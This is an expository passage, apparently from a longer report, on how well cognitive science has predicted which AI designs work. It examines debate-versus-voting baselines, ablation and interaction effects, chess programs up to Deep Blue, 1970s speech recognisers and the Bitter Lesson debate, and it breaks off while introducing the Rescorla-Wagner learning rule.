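# How well cognitive science has predicted which AI designs work

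## What it means for the study of the mind to predict an AI design

Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, and it draws on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from it since the 1950s, when they wrote chess programs with human players in mind, and they still explain new systems by comparing them with human memory, attention or the layout of the brain. They often use these comparisons to argue that a design works, or will work, because it copies something about how people or brains work. An inspiration claim is an argument of this kind. Such a claim may be wrong even when the design improves on its predecessors, because the improvement may come from more computing power, more data or better settings rather than from the borrowed idea.

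Debate between AI models shows why it is hard to say whether the study of the mind predicted that a design would work. Several copies of a language model (a program that writes text) answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. This resembles a committee, which suggests that discussion helps because different minds bring different views. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested that explanation on 23 models. A single copy got 80.4% of the questions right, averaged over four sets of questions, and three copies debating for three rounds got 84.4%. But three copies over three rounds produce nine answers, and when the same model answered nine times with no exchange, taking the most common answer gave a score of 84.8%. Giving the debaters personalities as unlike one another as possible lowered their accuracy to 81.9%.

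### Source, justification, prediction

An AI design can start from a fact about people or brains. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review that argues for closer ties between the two fields, describes neuroscience as a rich source of ideas for new algorithms. But the source of an idea does not explain why the finished system works. Gershman (2024) argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that the borrowing is always loose, since nobody could copy every detail, and that choosing which details to copy already requires a theory of computation that the biological data do not supply. If the borrowing is loose enough, any design could be called "inspired by the brain".

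People can also use a psychological idea to justify a design that already exists. Engineers find something that works, someone notices that it resembles a finding in psychology, and people then cite the resemblance as the reason it works. Hassabis and colleagues defend a careful version of this reasoning. They argue that if neuroscientists discover that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, the discovery is evidence that the algorithm belongs in a general intelligence and deserves more work. Gershman calls this convergence and thinks it is a more plausible guide than inspiration, though a weaker one. Gershman also concludes from the history that ideas mostly moved from engineering to neuroscience.

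Dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each example, shows how little a story of this kind may matter to the result. Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the random firing of biological neurons. The paper that introduced it speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) commends the paper for keeping the speculation in a section marked "Motivation". Dropout works equally well whichever story is true, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

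The study of the mind predicts an AI design when it implies, before anyone has run the comparison, that systems with a certain property will outperform systems without it, and the comparison could show otherwise. Philosophers disagree about why it should matter that the prediction came first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the dispute. Karl Popper held that a result confirms a theory only if a different result would have refuted it. John Maynard Keynes held that the date adds nothing. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds support the hypothesis.

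A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why prediction is appealing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last. Most people would trust the second person more, because that person seems to have a method. Theories of the mind are so plentiful and flexible that somebody can nearly always find one to fit a finished system, which is like reciting the 99 tosses. Keynes's objection still limits what a prediction can show. Ferreira and colleagues tested a real prediction, since it could fail and did, but they present it as intuitive rather than deriving it from experiments on human groups. Its failure therefore counts more against a common view of people than against any result in psychology.

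### What the systems are made of

A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets these parameters. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. People still choose other settings, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of layers, and searching for good ones is called tuning.

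Every learning system also has an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that makes it favour some solutions over others before it sees data. A method that can only draw straight lines assumes the pattern is straight. Many inspiration claims amount to the idea that human minds have a good inductive bias and engineers should copy it.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The user supplies an opening text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. The model usually picks each piece with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

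### Other explanations for a gain

When a design with a borrowed idea beats an older one on a benchmark, the simplest alternative explanation is size. A new module adds parameters, and bigger networks tend to do better whether or not they resemble anything in a brain. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave two models of one family eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The larger solved 39.3 on average and the smaller 31.0. When prompted to use strategies that students learn, the larger model solved 37 with trying small cases first and 39 with working backwards.

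Changing the training data can have the same effect as changing the design. Engineers often enlarge a small training set by adding altered copies of its examples, such as rotated or recoloured images or reworded sentences. When researchers introduce a new design together with a new way of making these copies, either change could account for an improvement.

Tuning is harder to see from outside. Researchers may spend weeks adjusting their own system and then run its rival on settings from an old paper. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an audit by Melis and colleagues, who tuned a series of language-modelling networks on equal terms. The plain LSTM, a network type hardly changed since 1997, outperformed newer designs whose published gains had come from better settings. Luck can also make a design look better than it is. One of the prompts that Nitarach tried, which told the model to write code first,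 scored 41 and looked like an improvement until two repeat runs gave 38 and 34. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?*, an essay critical of such language, argues that implementation choices like these matter so much that in most cases it is extremely hard to tell whether the brain-inspired intuition or its implementation was responsible for the result.

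Test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer, such as extra steps, samples or model calls. Adding more can improve results a great deal without any idea borrowed from the study of the mind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one large language model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K when it answered each question 40 times and the most common answer was used. Designs that imitate reflection, discussion or second thoughts nearly always make extra model calls, so when they improve results, the added compute is the first alternative explanation to rule out.

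The last rival explanation is that systems with several cooperating models may do better because their instructions are carefully written. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that a single model with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method they tested. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example.

### Ablations, matched baselines and parts that interact

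Researchers usually look for the source of a gain with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system, hold the rest fixed and measure how much that part contributes. *ZenBrain* (2026), which describes a memory system whose parts have names such as "sleep" and "neuromodulator", switches off fifteen components one at a time at three levels of difficulty. Six of them make no positive difference at any level. The paper explains that the test could not detect an effect from five of these, because four multiply every score by the same constant, which cannot change a ranking, and the fifth acts only under a condition that never occurs in the test. The test also uses stand-ins for the components, run on simulated values, instead of the working code. Removing the sleep component hurts at every level, which shows that the simulation depends on it but does not show that sleep is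 a good model for machine memory.

Even a cleaner ablation compares a system with a copy of itself that lacks one part. The builders tuned everything else with that part in place, so the copy runs on settings chosen for a different system. Removing a module may also remove its parameters and its share of the compute, in which case the drop in performance partly reflects the smaller size. The copy is still the builders' own design, whereas a sceptic usually wants a comparison with a simple method given the same resources.

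A matched baseline is a simpler system given the same parameters, data, tuning effort and compute as the design it is compared with. Beating one is stronger evidence for a design than passing an ablation test, because it rules out several ordinary explanations at once, such as extra compute or tuning. The comparison can also favour the idea borrowed from cognitive science. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested whether debate between agents helps infer product attributes that a shop listing leaves unstated. A single model call got 85.68% right, a vote over ten calls got 86.69%, and a debate between two agents over five rounds, also ten calls, got 87.91%. Voting accounts for 1.0 of the 2.2 points gained over a single call, and something in the exchange between the agents accounts for the rest.

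Deciding what to match between the systems being compared takes judgement. Debaters reread their opponents' answers, so a debate processes more text than a vote with the same number of calls. Ferreira and colleagues measured 3.4 times as much text in their tests, and the debates still only tied with the votes. The last 1.2 points in *MADIAVE* could come from the extra reading as easily as from anything that resembles human argument. Lipton and Steinhardt are also right that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Error analysis and robustness checks can show things that removing a component will not.

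Parts also interact, which is why removing them one by one can mislead. The remedy is to run every combination. With one module, on or off, and one budget, low or high, there are four systems to test. Write M₁₀ for the accuracy with the module on and the budget low, and the others likewise. The interaction is then

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

It is zero when the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. In the invented figures below, the plain system scores 60% and the full system 70% in every row.

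| | Module off, budget low | Module on, budget low | Module off, budget high | Module on, budget high | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 60 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 0 |
| Useful only together | 60 | 60 | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| Substitutes | 60 | 69 | 69 | 70 | −8 |

A paper that reports only the first and fourth cells would show the same ten-point gain in all three rows. In the top row, the budget accounts for eight of the ten points. In the middle row, removing the module lowers the score by eight points and cutting the budget lowers it by ten. These losses add up to eighteen points, so the losses in an ablation are not shares of the total gain. In the bottom row, removing the module from the full system lowers the score by only one point, but adding it at the low budget raises the score by nine.

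Full tests of this kind are rare because they take many runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) notes that four parts need sixteen runs, and its own experiment covered a carefully chosen half of them. The runs also have to treat each combination fairly. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), on a recommendation system, trains all eight combinations of three parts separately on the same total budget. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language models. Some components that hurt performance on their own helped when combined with certain others. Still, adding up the separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, so interactions may matter less than separate effects in practice. Access to tools brought 70% of the total value, and planning, the component with the most human-sounding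 name, had a negative effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 60% accuracy, and a new "human-like" design that calls the model five times per question, with some form of reflection between calls, gets 70%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the ten-point gain comes from reflection, because the extra calls alone might also raise accuracy.

The matched baseline is five calls with no reflection and a majority vote. If the calls are independent, the vote is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

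10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 = 0.683

Voting alone scores 68.3%, which matches 8.3 of the ten points. The remaining 1.7 points are hard to distinguish from noise because the standard error of a score near 70% is about 1.4 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

Real calls are not independent, because they share the question, and a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. Its average is 60%, but the vote gets 94.2% on the easy half and 31.7% on the hard half, or 63.0% overall, a gain of three points instead of the 8.3 from independent calls. If the split is 90% and 30%, the vote gets 57.7%, which is worse than a single call. Voting makes the model's usual answer more certain, whether or not that answer is right. So someone has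 to run the vote to find out what reflection is worth, because the arithmetic alone cannot settle it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much real questions differ in this way. They divided the variance of the success rate across a benchmark's questions by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. The result is 0 when all questions are equally hard for the model and 1 when the model always gets some right and always gets the others wrong. It is 0.17 for the 80/40 split and 0.375 for the 90/30 split. Using records of 10,000 answers per question, for two models on two mathematics benchmarks, they found values between 0.41 and 0.61. One of the models was right on 77% of single tries at GSM8K. With voting, its accuracy levelled off at 87%, whereas the accuracy of independent voters would have approached 100%.

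Voting works better on questions with open-ended answers than on two-option questions, because wrong answers are spread across many possibilities and the correct answer only has to be the most common one. A small model in the same study got about 27% of competition problems right on a single try and 45% with a vote, although it was right more than half the time on only 20% of them.

Nitarach reports a negative correlation between attempts on all nineteen problems where it could be computed, and infers that varied strategies have nothing left to improve. The estimate doesn't support that inference because it takes the success rate from the same N attempts it is testing. The formula then gives −1/(N − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong answers, which is −0.143 for eight attempts. The study's contest scores are better evidence than its explanation of them.

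### Five verdicts, and how the cases were chosen

Each case in the following sections ends in one of five verdicts.

- Confirmed: the idea came from the study of minds before the design existed, and a controlled comparison shows that the borrowed mechanism gives the gain.
- Explained by something simpler: the gain is real, but a matched baseline without the borrowed mechanism gets most of it.
- No lasting gain: the design did not beat ordinary methods once researchers had properly tuned or scaled these.
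- Named afterwards: the design came from engineering or mathematics, and somebody added the comparison with the mind later.
- Not separated: no experiment yet distinguishes the borrowed mechanism from its rivals.

Confirmed is deliberately hard to earn because it requires both the right history and the right experiment. Named afterwards describes only the history, so a design with that verdict may still work extremely well. Ties need some care. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that failing to find a difference does not show that two methods are equal. Researchers who want to claim equality should say beforehand how large a gap they would still call "the same", and check that the whole margin of error falls within it. Few comparisons in this field do this, and when a tie rests on a small test, Not separated is often the fairer label.

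This report includes a case if a controlled comparison or an open contest exists for it, or if it is central to the debate over what AI owes to the study of the mind. The cases are not a random sample, so the tally of verdicts does not show how often inspiration from the mind works in general. Ideas that failed in the laboratory were mostly never published, which makes the record look better than it should. Critics bias it in the other direction, because they tend to re-test the designs that attracted the most attention and the boldest claims, and they often find smaller gains than the original papers did.

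## Chess and speech programs modelled on human experts, 1950s to 1997

Chess gave researchers an early chance to test whether a design inspired by human thinking would work. A psychologist had studied strong players before anyone had a working chess program, and his findings suggested a particular kind of program. Tournaments could then show whether that kind beat the others.

### Few moves, much knowledge

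In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players an unfamiliar chess position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than the weaker players but did not look much further ahead, and they seldom examined more than a hundred positions before deciding. They seemed to notice the promising moves at once and spend their time checking them. Later studies found that stronger players do search a little deeper.

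William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the source of this skill in memory. In 1973 they showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master put about 16 pieces back correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have learned a large number of "chunks", familiar groups of a few pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns, and that recognising a chunk brings to mind the moves that suit it. Simon and another colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

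A programmer following these results would write a program that examines few moves and applies a lot of knowledge to each. Simon had already tried this in the 1950s with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. The award citation printed with Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* credits them with basic contributions to both AI and the psychology of human cognition, and their chess program belonged to both fields. It worked through goals such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves, and the program played the first proposed move that scored high enough. The program played weakly, although Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

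Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on Pioneer, a program meant to choose moves as a master does. It traced the paths along which pieces could attack a target and examined only the moves that affected those paths. Pioneer solved some difficult composed positions but never became a competitive player. David Wilkins's PARADISE, which he wrote at Stanford University in the late 1970s, came closer to psychologists' account of how experts play. Its rules matched patterns on the board and suggested plans, and a small search then checked each plan. PARADISE examined tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a human master would, where other programs examined many thousands. It handled only middle-game positions in which one side could win by tactics, so it could not play a whole game.

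### Searching every move

The rival approach needs no theory of how people think. A program builds a tree of possible continuations, in which each step is one move by one player, called a ply. At a chosen depth it stops and scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It then works back up the tree, taking the highest score where it is the program's turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's, because the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program. Programmers call this minimax. A full-width search applies it to every legal move, while a selective search discards moves that look bad before examining them.

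Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax but usually examines far fewer positions. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it with a score of 3 after the opponent's best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it with 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can abandon B without checking other replies. As it searches down the tree, the program tracks the score it can already guarantee itself (alpha) and the score to which the opponent can already hold it (beta). It drops a branch as soon as alpha reaches or passes beta.

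With *b* legal moves in each position and an even depth of *d* ply, plain minimax scores *b*ᵈ positions. Alpha-beta scores only 2*b*^(d/2) − 1 if it always tries the best move first. For 35 moves and 6 ply, that is about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Iterative deepening improves the move order with little extra computation. The program searches to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the best move from the previous search. Programs also store positions they have already scored, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same one.

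Unlike alpha-beta, which drops only moves that cannot change the result, a selective program drops moves that a rule scores as unpromising, and the rule will sometimes be wrong. If it keeps the right move 95% of the time, the chance that it keeps all five moves of a five-ply combination is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The program would therefore miss nearly a quarter of such combinations, and missing one could be enough to lose to a strong opponent.

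David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, who wrote the leading American chess program of the 1970s, began with a selective search. In 1973 they rewrote the program from scratch as Chess 4.0. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychology professor at Northwestern, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" (Chess Programming Wiki, *Chess (Program)*). Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, calls the switch a major turning point and links it to the speed of the new computers. In January 1974 Chess 4.0 tied for third place in a tournament with 50 human players and earned a performance rating of 1736, the level of a good club player.

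Tournament titles do not show that the switch from selective to full-width search made the program stronger. Slate and Atkin (1988) report in *Chess 4.5* that their programs won the US computer championship in 1970, 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1975. Selective versions won the first three titles, so the program was already the US champion before the switch. The selective version won all three games in 1972, and the full-width version won three and drew one in 1973.

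Better evidence came from Belle, a chess machine with special hardware that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. Thompson played copies of Belle against one another that had the same chess knowledge and differed only in how many ply they searched. Each extra ply added around 200 rating points on average, enough for the deeper copy to score about 75% of the points, and the gain shrank at greater depths. Matches between near-identical programs tend to exaggerate such gaps, because the deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent does and a little further ahead.

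Thompson's experiment measured the value of depth but did not compare it with human-like selection. The two approaches competed at the 1980 world computer championship, where Belle tied for first with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. The comparison was uneven because Belle had special hardware and Chaos did not. But full-width search had a lasting advantage as hardware improved, because it was simple enough to put on a chip, unlike rules such as those in PARADISE.

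### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, grew out of this line of work. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his goals for Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million a second for the longer searches of the 1997 match, roughly 800 times as many. With perfect move ordering, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of the typical 35 legal moves, so a factor of 800 adds a little under four ply. Belle usually searched eight or nine ply, and Deep Blue's three-minute search averaged 12.2.

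Deep Blue was faster than Belle, and it also searched differently. Its builders gave up about two ply of full-width search to make room for a selective search on top. They traced this choice to a correspondence game that Deep Thought had lost to a human player, Mike Valvo, who had plainly calculated much further ahead than the machine. The team concluded that strong players see deeper than any uniform search can reach, and had the machine extend lines in which one side forces the other's replies. Each forcing move earned its line a fraction of a ply in credit, and once a line had enough credit, the machine used it to search that line deeper. The machine still searched every line to a reasonable depth, which the team called "insurance" against simple errors.

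The evaluation function on Deep Blue's chess chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team created most of the features and set most of their weights by hand. For example, a rook earned points for standing on a column with no pawn of its own side. If there was such a pawn but it might soon capture and so open the column, the rook received about half as many points. Campbell and colleagues write that this exception was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. Grandmasters also compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards moves that strong players had preferred.

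Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Between the matches, the number of patterns rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000 and the number of chess chips from 216 to 480. The team judged that the search was already good enough and spent most of the year on the evaluation, which suggests they thought the evaluation was the weaker part. Six games were too few to separate the effects of the two changes, and Campbell and colleagues say that no single factor explains the win.

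Deep Blue used grandmasters' opinions of which positions are good, but it did not choose moves as de Groot's players did, by recognising a few candidates and checking them. Programs that tried to work that way never played as well as those that searched every move, so the verdict on chess programs modelled on human players is "No lasting gain". This does not refute Chase and Simon's psychology, even if it was a poor guide for programmers. A person can examine only a few positions a minute and so must rely mostly on recognition, but a computer has no such limit.

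Selectivity returned to chess programs in another form, null-move pruning. The program lets the opponent move twice in a row and runs a shallow search. If its own position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed, it drops that line. This takes hardly any chess knowledge. The Deep Blue team left the method out for lack of evidence and wrote afterwards that pruning might have improved their search significantly. Drawing on Deep Blue's matches, DeCoste argued in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that researchers would have to justify more complex approaches against the baseline Deep Blue supplied.

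### Cooperating experts and one big network

Speech recognition allowed a closer comparison, because two systems from the same university ran on the same task. In 1971 a group led by Newell proposed a five-year programme to the US defence research agency, now called DARPA. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the target as a system that would understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a constrained subject, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The system was allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

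HEARSAY-II, built at Carnegie Mellon, was based on an account of what a listener does. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues argue in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that a speaker turns an intention into words, syllables and finally sounds, so a listener has to undo these steps, with uncertainty at each one. A listener may be unsure whether one word was "till" or "tell" and whether a later one was "rings" or "brings". HEARSAY-II divided the job among separate programs called knowledge sources, including one that classified sounds, one that proposed words and one that parsed phrases. Each could post guesses to a shared store called the blackboard or revise another program's guesses there. A scheduler gave computing time to the most promising guesses first. The design drew on linguistics for its levels of description and on psychology for the idea that understanding moves back and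 forth between them.

HARPY, also from Carnegie Mellon, used the same grammar and the same routines for cutting speech into segments, but without the cooperation. A compiler built one network from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of every word and the rules for how words run together. Every path through the network from start to end was an acceptable sentence. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To recognise a sentence, HARPY matched the incoming segments against the network from left to right. At each step it kept the best-scoring path and every path within a set margin of it, and dropped the rest. This method, called beam search, typically matched only about 3% of the nodes. When the speech was unclear, many paths scored about equally and the search widened automatically.

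Erman and colleagues reproduce the official results from September 1976, which include two systems built elsewhere. The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the last system. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test sentences | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
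|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| HEARSAY-II, simpler grammar | 1,011 | 33 | 22 | 9% | 85 |
| HEARSAY-II, harder grammar | 1,011 | 46 | 22 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and the SDC system used much looser grammars, so we can't infer much about their designs from their error rates. HARPY and HEARSAY-II can be compared, and HARPY was both more accurate and faster. The accuracy gap on the simpler grammar is uncertain because HEARSAY-II's 9% error rate represents only two errors in 22 sentences. Reddy reports that HEARSAY-II misunderstood 16% of a larger set of about 100 sentences from the training data. HARPY clearly needed less computation, whichever accuracy figure is used.

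Experiments on HEARSAY-II had seemed to support its design. In one, the builders replaced the scheduler, which chose the most promising guess to pursue first, with a fixed routine that ran every knowledge source in turn. The share of sentences not recognised word for word rose from 29% to 48%, and processing time more than doubled. But HARPY performed better than HEARSAY-II without such a scheduler. The experiment therefore showed that the scheduler helped HEARSAY-II, but not whether speech recognisers needed one. Even within HEARSAY-II, guesses about sounds and syllables were too unreliable to guide the search, and moving freely between levels, as the builders had intended, made performance worse there.

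Erman and colleagues offer three explanations for HARPY's lead over HEARSAY-II. HARPY was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer, it had better rules for how words run together, and its builders had debugged and tuned it much more. Only the first concerns the basic design. They add that HEARSAY-II's builders could have adopted the better rules, and that they had reorganised its knowledge sources very late in the project. The gap might therefore have been narrower if the two systems had had equally good rules and equal tuning. Erman and colleagues also expected HARPY's network to become unmanageable with richer language.

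The verdict on HEARSAY-II's cooperating experts is "No lasting gain", at least for speech, because a simpler and better-tuned system beat it on the one task they shared. Other researchers used the blackboard for protein crystallography and image understanding, among other things, and the psychologist David Rumelhart used it to model human reading. The verdict on HARPY is "Named afterwards". Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that the design came from systematic tests of two earlier systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Newell later worked out in detail how HARPY might serve as a model of human speech understanding.

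### Ablation comes over from brain research

The HEARSAY systems also prompted the use of the term "ablation" in AI. Researchers credit Newell with introducing it in a tutorial on speech understanding, which he gave at a 1974 symposium and published the following year. The term came from biology. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and noted which abilities the animals lost, and ablation became a standard method for finding out what a brain region does. Newell saw a similar problem in speech systems, because engineers knew what they had designed each component to do but not how much it contributed to overall performance.

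Removing a part to test its contribution works only if the system still runs without it, though less well. Researchers could do this with Hearsay-I and HEARSAY-II because the knowledge sources in those systems never called one another directly. HARPY's compiler had combined its knowledge into a single network, so researchers had to compile a new network to leave something out.

Brain researchers already knew that removing a part and seeing what goes wrong can mislead them about what the part does. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out around 1960 that removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that this doesn't show the part's job was to suppress howling.

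Ablation is the clearest example in this period of a method that AI took from the study of brains and kept. It is a way of examining machines and includes no advice about how to build them, so none of the five verdicts applies.

### Statistical models take over

Both Carnegie Mellon systems relied on knowledge that people had written down. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a problem of probability instead. Given a recording *A*, the recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that maximises

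P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, which the group estimated by counting short word sequences in large amounts of text. P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, which they estimated with hidden Markov models. These models describe a word as a chain of hidden states, each with a probability of leading to the next and a probability of producing each kind of sound. An algorithm adjusts these probabilities until they fit a set of recordings, so no linguist has to set them.

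James Baker's Dragon, one of HARPY's two ancestors, had already used a Markov model at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Across a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Lowerre kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities. The statistical approach restored them and used far more data. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* lists the milestones: a 1983 paper by Jelinek and his IBM colleagues Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer, Mercer's 1985 remark "There is no data like more data", and a 1988 talk in which Jelinek joked that, in the usual version, the recogniser got better whenever he fired a linguist. Recognisers of the 1980s still used some of the linguists' work, including basic speech sounds as units and pronunciation dictionaries that people had compiled.

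### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from reward, drew a general lesson from these episodes in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build in what they know about a problem because it helps within the span of a project. Over a slightly longer time, computers become much cheaper, the built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way, and a method that can use the extra computation overtakes it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own understanding and find it hard to give up.

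Sutton's first example is chess. He writes that the methods that beat Kasparov rested on "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. This is a fair account of the broad history, in which programs that imitated human choice lost to a method that improved with every generation of hardware. But it leaves out much of Deep Blue, which had about 8,000 hand-made features. Its builders spent most of their last year on those features, and several grandmasters worked on its openings. Sutton's essay sets human knowledge against computation, but Deep Blue combined the two. The winning chess programs stopped imitating how people choose moves, but they still used human knowledge of the game.

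Speech fits Sutton's essay less well than chess does. Sutton says that the DARPA competition set methods full of human knowledge against newer statistical ones, based on hidden Markov models, that used much more computation, and that the statistical methods won. But in the official results, HARPY won with the least computation of the four systems, a third of what HEARSAY-II used and less than a tenth of what the rules allowed. It had a hand-written grammar and no transition probabilities. It considered more alternatives than HEARSAY-II, but Lowerre and Reddy had reduced the computation each one needed. The victory Sutton describes came in the following decade, when recorded speech and computing power had become plentiful, and that period supports him well.

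Others have since looked for the pattern elsewhere. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which reports strong adherence to Sutton's principles. It also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general methods for stabilising training beat improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The conference study measures what researchers came to believe and do as much as what worked.

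Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within a week in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. His main point was that learning still relies on human ingenuity, which people now apply to designing the networks. Image-recognition networks, then the most celebrated success of learning, work because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Learning that from scratch would take far more computation. Brooks also wanted to count the work people do in choosing a suitable network for each new problem. He added that such networks need many more examples than a person does, that their energy use was growing, and that the steady fall in the cost of computing, on which Sutton's argument depends, was slowing.

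Sutton and Brooks disagree partly because they define building in human knowledge differently. Sutton objects mainly to building in the contents of minds, such as a grandmaster's list of good features, and allows general procedures. Brooks counts any design decision by a person, including alpha-beta pruning, and under that definition almost nothing could confirm Sutton's lesson. Under Sutton's definition, Deep Blue's evaluation function is an exception to the lesson, at least until machines could learn a better one.

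Campbell and colleagues report an early sign of that change. Before the 1997 match, they tried a tool that adjusted weights automatically by comparing the machine's play with that of experts. They applied it to the features that describe how well pawns shelter the king, and found that the weights they had chosen by hand were systematically too low. They raised those weights, and there is some evidence that the machine played better afterwards.

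## Learning from reward and replayed memories, 1972 to 2020

Deep Blue's tuning tool relied on experts' play, but in reinforcement learning a program learns with no expert to copy, by trying actions and finding out how well they turn out. The program receives a number called the reward and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Psychologists had studied how animals learn from food and punishment since the 1890s, and the field took the word "reinforcement" from them. Reinforcement learning has at least as strong a claim as any other part of AI to have benefited from the study of minds.

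### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

A dog that hears a sound before each meal comes to salivate at the sound. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that such learning requires more than two events occurring close together in time, which psychologists had long assumed was enough. In a version of his experiment that uses food, a rat first learns that a light predicts a meal. The experimenter then repeatedly presents the light and a tone together, followed by a meal. When tested afterwards, the rat expects food after the light but not after the tone. Rats that receive the light and tone together from the start do learn that the tone predicts food. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because learning about the light first prevents the rat from learning about the tone.

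Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale University, published an explanation in 1972. They proposed that an animal learns only when an outcome differs from what it expected. Each cue has a strength V, and after each trial every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = a × (R − V_total)

R is the strength the food can support, V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and a is a learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

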